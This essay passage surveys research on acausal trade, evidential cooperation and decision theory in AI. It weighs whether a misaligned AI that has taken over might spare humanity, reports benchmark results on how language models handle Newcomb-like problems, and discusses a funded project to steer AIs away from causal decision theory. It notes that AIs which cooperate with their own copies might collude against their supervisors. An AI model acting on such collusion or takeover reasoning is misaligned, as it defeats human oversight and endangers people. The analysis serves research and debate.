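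A trillionth may be too low an estimate of what the AI would give up by sparing humanity, because working around people could slow it down. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay makes about one part in five billion of the reachable universe unreachable. Allowing for aliens who might get there first, Matolcsi estimates the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. At a weight of 0.15, the offer is still worth about 15 times that loss.

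These terms are terrible for the successor if one counts only resources. Faville thinks this makes them attractive to a misaligned AI. The AI could use its profit in later trades with other agents, so the deal wouldn't compete much with its other opportunities. This partly answers Soares's worry about rival bids.

### Why the trade might fail

Faville lists several reasons why an updateless AI might still refuse. It might have a better opportunity that can't wait, or one that needs all its resources. It might dislike keeping people alive so much that no gain from the trade makes up for it. The successor might also restrict what the AI can do with the resources it receives, making them less valuable to it. Matolcsi, for example, would forbid the torture of sentient beings on the ten planets.

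Finding partners could also take more resources than the trade is worth. Faville considers this plausible for aliens with limited computing power, but not for a misaligned AI built on Earth if the search alone is counted. They allow that each trade might increase the resources needed for later ones. An AI that planned to make many trades might then skip a small one with humanity's successor.

The most serious doubt is whether the AI would follow updateless decision theory. Faville is unsure how strongly AIs built on Earth would converge on it. An updateful AI that has learned its partner doesn't exist has no reason to keep its side of the trade. A commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out that timing might also be a problem. An AI gives up the most by sparing people during its takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant agents, so it may kill everyone before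 it can trade.

Soares raised another difficulty in a comment that appears just after Faville's. He doesn't address Faville's points, and he says he had mentioned the difficulty elsewhere in the discussion, so he was probably adding to his exchange with Greenblatt. He asks how a distant trader could work out that it was *our* civilisation that died, rather than some other plausible civilisation that never existed. He measures the trader's remaining uncertainty in bits of entropy. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidate civilisations and halves what the trader can offer for any one of them.

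He compares the problem to gas that started in the corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles, but much harder to find one that could really have come from the corner. Suppose one in a billion related branches survives, which amounts to about 30 bits, and another 50 bits of uncertainty remain. The total is then 80 bits, so the survivors don't have enough to trade for a star.

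Matolcsi answered that the misaligned AI is just as uncertain about which worlds are real. If civilisations align AI in half of all branches, and each successful one runs two simulations of a takeover, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that can't tell them apart should think it is 2/3 likely to be in a simulation, whatever strange details it notices about its world.

They agreed to bet $100 on the question, but while they were settling the terms, Soares conceded that this part of his argument was wrong. If AIs can't tell the two cases apart, they do better overall by accepting such offers. Soares still thought that the proposal amounted to selling humanity to aliens, and that the result would probably be weird rather than nice.

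### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

A misaligned AI might also spare people without making a trade. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) starts from the idea that the universe may contain many agents who reason alike but want different things. Suppose each can either gain one unit for its own goal or do something worth three units to the others. Each gets one unit if all are selfish and three if all help.

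Suppose an EDT agent's choice to help is evidence that raises the probability of the others helping by r. By helping, the agent gains 3r on average and gives up 1, so it should help if r is above 1/3. The reasoning is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy, except that the other players have different goals and may be very far away.

In an acausal trade, an agent predicts what its partner will do and makes what it gives in return depend on that prediction. An agent practising ECL needs a rough idea of what distant agents value and some reason to think that they make decisions similarly to itself, but it doesn't need to predict any particular partner. It also doesn't need to be updateless, because its choice can still be evidence about other agents after it has learned its own situation.

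In a discussion of *acausal normalcy* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant concludes that ECL implies a single best compromise between everyone's values, and that agents who depart from it miss out on gains from trade. An agent's own values should then have only a minor influence on what it does, since they are one sample among countless others. The agent should also consider how resources are distributed and which values it is well placed to help. A misaligned AI that accepted this might spare humanity because enough distant agents would want it to and doing so would require few of its resources.

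The main objection is that the correlation may be too weak. DiGiovanni's doubts about correlated bargaining apply here too, since agents who endorse the same decision theory can still model a situation differently. An AI that has just taken over a planet may also reason most like other AIs that have done the same. If few of those care about people, a compromise among them may not protect humanity. The values of agents one will never observe are also hard to estimate, and a CDT agent rejects ECL altogether.

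### Faville's estimates

Faville tentatively gives humanity a 30% chance of surviving misalignment "to a substantial extent" through some sort of insurance trade, assuming it doesn't survive to that extent in another way that takes fewer resources. They are "pretty uncertain" about ECL, but give a 15% chance of survival through something like it and 10% through schemes that look similar but differ more substantially. Greenblatt had made a "wild guess" that insurance schemes were 35% likely to matter on his own view of the risk and 20% likely on Soares's.

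Faville's three figures can't simply be added to give 55%. The 30% applies only if nothing that takes fewer resources has already saved humanity, a condition Faville doesn't attach to the other two. Suppose ECL and the similar schemes were the only ways to survive that took fewer resources than insurance, and never both applied. They would save humanity in 25% of cases and insurance in 30% of the remaining 75%, for a total of 47.5%. But Faville doesn't say which ways take fewer resources, and there are others, such as an AI that cares slightly about people. An AI might also have more than one of these reasons to spare humanity, and then adding the figures would count the same survival twice.

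## Why might an AI's decision theory matter even if alignment fails?

Faville wrote at length about how an insurance trade might save people from a misaligned AI, but doesn't think working out such schemes is very important or urgent. In a footnote to the same comment, Faville adds that understanding the broader dynamics of acausal interactions, which determine when insurance would work, "could be very important and time-sensitive". In another footnote, Faville admits to a selfish interest in how large a share of people like us end up in good situations, but cares more about reducing the measure of people in terrible situations, and more still about using any bargaining power humanity has for "less parochial goals".

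### Some failures are worse than others

This ranking reflects a view that Faville states in two older comments. One is a reply to "dying with dignity", Yudkowsky's phrase for working to improve humanity's odds against AI even when they look hopeless. Faville argues that how bad the failure is also matters, and that people who are pessimistic about winning should probably put more effort into limiting the loss.

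The other comment responds to a post about reasons to make worst-case assumptions in AI safety. Faville argues there that maximising the chance of success isn't enough if some failures are much worse than others. They call this the main reason they prioritise s-risks over ordinary existential risks from AI, such as human extinction.

Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary failure loses 1 unit of value and a failure with astronomical suffering loses 100. A project that lowers the chance of an ordinary failure by one percentage point prevents an average loss of 0.01 units. A project that lowers the chance of the worse failure by only 0.1 percentage points prevents an average loss of 0.1 units, ten times as much. The result depends heavily on the figure of 100, which nobody knows how to measure. Faville also excludes "Pascalian" risks, which are so improbable that only their enormous stakes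 make them seem worth considering.

### Research that could help without alignment

Faville connects this priority to decision theory in a comment about which research is worth doing when advanced AI may be close. The comment quotes the assumption that once people solve alignment, an aligned superintelligence will determine the shape of the future. Faville objects that the aligned AI might encounter a more powerful alien AI. What people build on Earth would then matter in the long run only by influencing the alien AI's decisions. Someone might also launch a coup using an AI that faithfully follows its user's intentions, and the resulting superintelligence might not serve humanity as a whole.

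Faville also thinks decision theory research could be useful even if alignment fails, because it could inform interventions on misaligned superintelligences to make the future go better for sentient beings on average. Even if advanced AI arrives soon, a lot of research might still get done first, because automated researchers could do much of the thinking.

The comment doesn't describe a particular intervention. Developers who fail to control an AI's goals could still get its decision theory right, because training shapes many dispositions at once. It is less clear that a good disposition would last as the AI became superintelligent.

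### The acausal safety project

Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen have the most developed programme on these questions. Faville isn't listed as a member, though Nguyen once managed the CLR summer fellowship that Faville took part in. The three describe their plans in a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. They asked for money mainly to pay Cooper's salary at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

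Their first aim is to reduce "spurious" tendencies towards CDT in AI systems, which come from accidents of training rather than good reasons. They think a CDT agent would cooperate less well with both distant agents and those it meets, and that others could exploit it through acausal "money pumps", series of deals that leave an agent poorer. If the AI is aligned, they say, handling acausal interactions badly could lose all of humanity's resources, while handling them well could multiply the value humanity creates.

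If the AI is misaligned, the hoped-for benefits go mostly to other civilisations. A cooperative AI would treat them better, and some of them would partly share human values. Unlike the insurance scheme, this intervention could succeed even if everyone on Earth died.

The team would also consider making misaligned AIs more open to mutually beneficial trade, or getting AIs to adopt safe Pareto improvements. They propose ordinary methods, including system prompts, new training data and instructions for the contractors who rate a model's answers.

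### How an AI could get stuck with CDT

The team argues that even a superintelligence could fail to correct a poor decision theory. In their view, an agent inclined towards CDT can get stuck with it, because CDT recommends keeping a theory much like itself.

For example, suppose two CDT agents of the same design, on distant planets, each build a successor. The successors will play the earlier prisoner's dilemma against each other without contact. Neither agent can affect what the other builds, so both build defectors, just as a CDT agent defects against its own copy. An EDT agent would consider that its twin will probably build the same thing, so it would build a cooperator.

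A CDT agent would choose differently if other players could inspect its successor before acting, because the successor's design would then affect their actions. It might build a successor that cooperates with anyone who can verify this. The proposal uses the term "son-of-CDT" for such a successor, which can make useful commitments but still ignores correlations that its maker could not cause. The team accepts that agents with other decision theories would likewise preserve their own theories, so by this argument an AI's initial decision theory matters whichever theory is correct.

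Training could set that starting point. The team says that most reinforcement learning with several agents leads to CDT-like behaviour. For example, a model might play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with training that reinforces the moves that earn more. If each copy randomises its choice independently, defecting earns more on average however often the other cooperates, as in the CDT calculation. Training then makes defection more likely, even though both copies would do better if both cooperated.

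One question in the proposal was whether training of this kind would also change a model's stated opinions. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, in such games. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory, across 1,000 sampled answers. This is direct evidence that, in at least one model, a habit learned in games can affect answers to abstract questions. It doesn't show whether the opinion would persist after further training or in a much more intelligent model.

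AI systems could also pass their views on to people. Most people know little about decision theory and find it much easier to ask a language model than an expert, so the team worries that early systems could shape humanity's opinions for a long time. The team says developers think little about the subject by default, so they may not notice this influence.

Developers might even want CDT agents, because training AIs towards CDT could make them easier to control, according to the team. This may be because a CDT agent assigned to monitor its own copy would see no reason to be lenient in the hope of similar treatment. The team thinks developers could accommodate this by training only particular AIs to follow CDT.

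### Which theory language models favour

The same team, with colleagues, published a benchmark in 2024 that tests how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do. Newcomb's problem resembles the earlier case with two transparent boxes, except that the box that may hold $1 million is closed. An EDT agent takes only the closed box, since that choice is strong evidence that it holds the money. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

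The benchmark, DTBench, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers. For example, some ask what a particular theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 ask which choice or theory the model favours. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions himself, which makes it harder for a model to do well by repeating published discussions.

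*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* recounts that, in the 2024 results, models that were better at decision theory were more likely to take one box. So were models that did better on a general knowledge test and in a ranking based on users' votes.

That post describes a further test of models available in early 2026. The models took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in a case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. This case has the same structure as Yudkowsky's chewing-gum example. CDT recommends taking both boxes and smoking, while a simple version of EDT recommends taking one box and abstaining. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, although some defenders of EDT would give the same answers. Both problems are famous, so the models may have learned the usual answers without following any one theory.

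Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices in a less familiar form by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and telling each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but less often as similarity rose further, until it stopped cooperating altogether.

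Some models treated the score, s, as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, so they also had to assume what it would do otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, a model that assumes the opposite choice should cooperate if s is above 5/7, as in the near-copy calculation. A model that assumes defection whenever the choices aren't linked expects 3s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if s is above 1/3. Kundu and colleagues found that models usually assumed defection. These different assumptions mean that two models could both accept EDT and still respond differently to the same score.

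In their written reasoning, the models mostly argued that cooperation was best for themselves and rarely mentioned the players' total welfare, which suggests that they weren't cooperating out of kindness. But their responses to the scores weren't always sensible. Three models cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were random noise. An agent that cooperates on evidence this poor would be easy to exploit.

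Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which again found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. Individual answers can be harder to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that model's release, describes a question in which an assistant checking a machine learning program notices that the program will make an AI behave more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent. Asked four times whether the assistant must warn the program's author, Opus 4.7 said no each time. The commentary calls this the CDT answer but notes that the question is obviously about other things too, and that a model might just think the warning unnecessary.

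These measurements give little support to the fear that language models already lean towards CDT, but the Kimi result suggests that later training could still push them that way. If models keep their current leanings, their advice may instead make people too confident in EDT, and the team's worry about premature lock-in would apply to EDT too.

### Could the work fail or do harm?

Thomas Larsen helped fund the project through Manifund, though he thought acausal interactions were so hard to reason about that the team might well make no progress. He also thought it was unclear whether progress would be good or bad overall. He funded the team because he trusted them to weigh the risks and thought some people should work on the problem. About six months later, after seeing fewer donations than he expected, he gave them the rest of his budget for such grants.

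Larsen didn't say how progress could do harm, but the team's point about control suggests one way. If AIs learn to cooperate with their copies, they may also cooperate against the people supervising them. Moving AIs away from CDT also wouldn't necessarily protect them from threats, since Faville's symmetry argument applies to updateless agents too. Faville has noted a similar problem with interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside an AI. If people could use its tools to verify an AI's statements, a dangerous AI might more easily persuade someone to give it internet access.

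Decades of debate about Newcomb's problem and similar cases have also produced no consensus on whether EDT or CDT is right, according to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026). The team says it wants people and AIs to reflect carefully before any theory becomes locked in. But it is openly more worried about CDT than the alternatives, so a committed causal theorist could reasonably object to its plans.

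Another objection is that people could leave this work to AI assistants. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, a forum post edited in March 2026, lists this among several alternatives to direct research. It calls for researchers to explain why they should work on such problems themselves if time is short or the problems are intractable. Faville's point about automated researchers could support either side, because plentiful research time makes a solution more likely but weakens the case for starting now.

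In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues for starting anyway, because today's theoretical work, even if far from practical use, gives researchers the judgement to direct later AIs towards useful questions. The acausal safety team adds that waiting may be too risky, because AIs could become good at persuasion and prediction before they are good at decision theory. They might then enter acausal interactions, or influence people's views, while still reasoning badly.

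*AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* describes a wider approach of preparing AIs to reason well about philosophically complex, high-stakes topics in general. Its author thinks this would achieve more than improving their reasoning about specific topics such as decision theory, but would be harder.

In a later update on Manifund, Nguyen reported that the team had itself moved towards the general problem. It had built a dataset to measure how well language models reason about questions with no available answer key, as in philosophy, and was using the dataset to develop an AI critic of written arguments. The team hopes that AI assistants like this critic will do much of the acausal research. But if training had already inclined the assistants towards one decision theory, they might judge the arguments for it too favourably.
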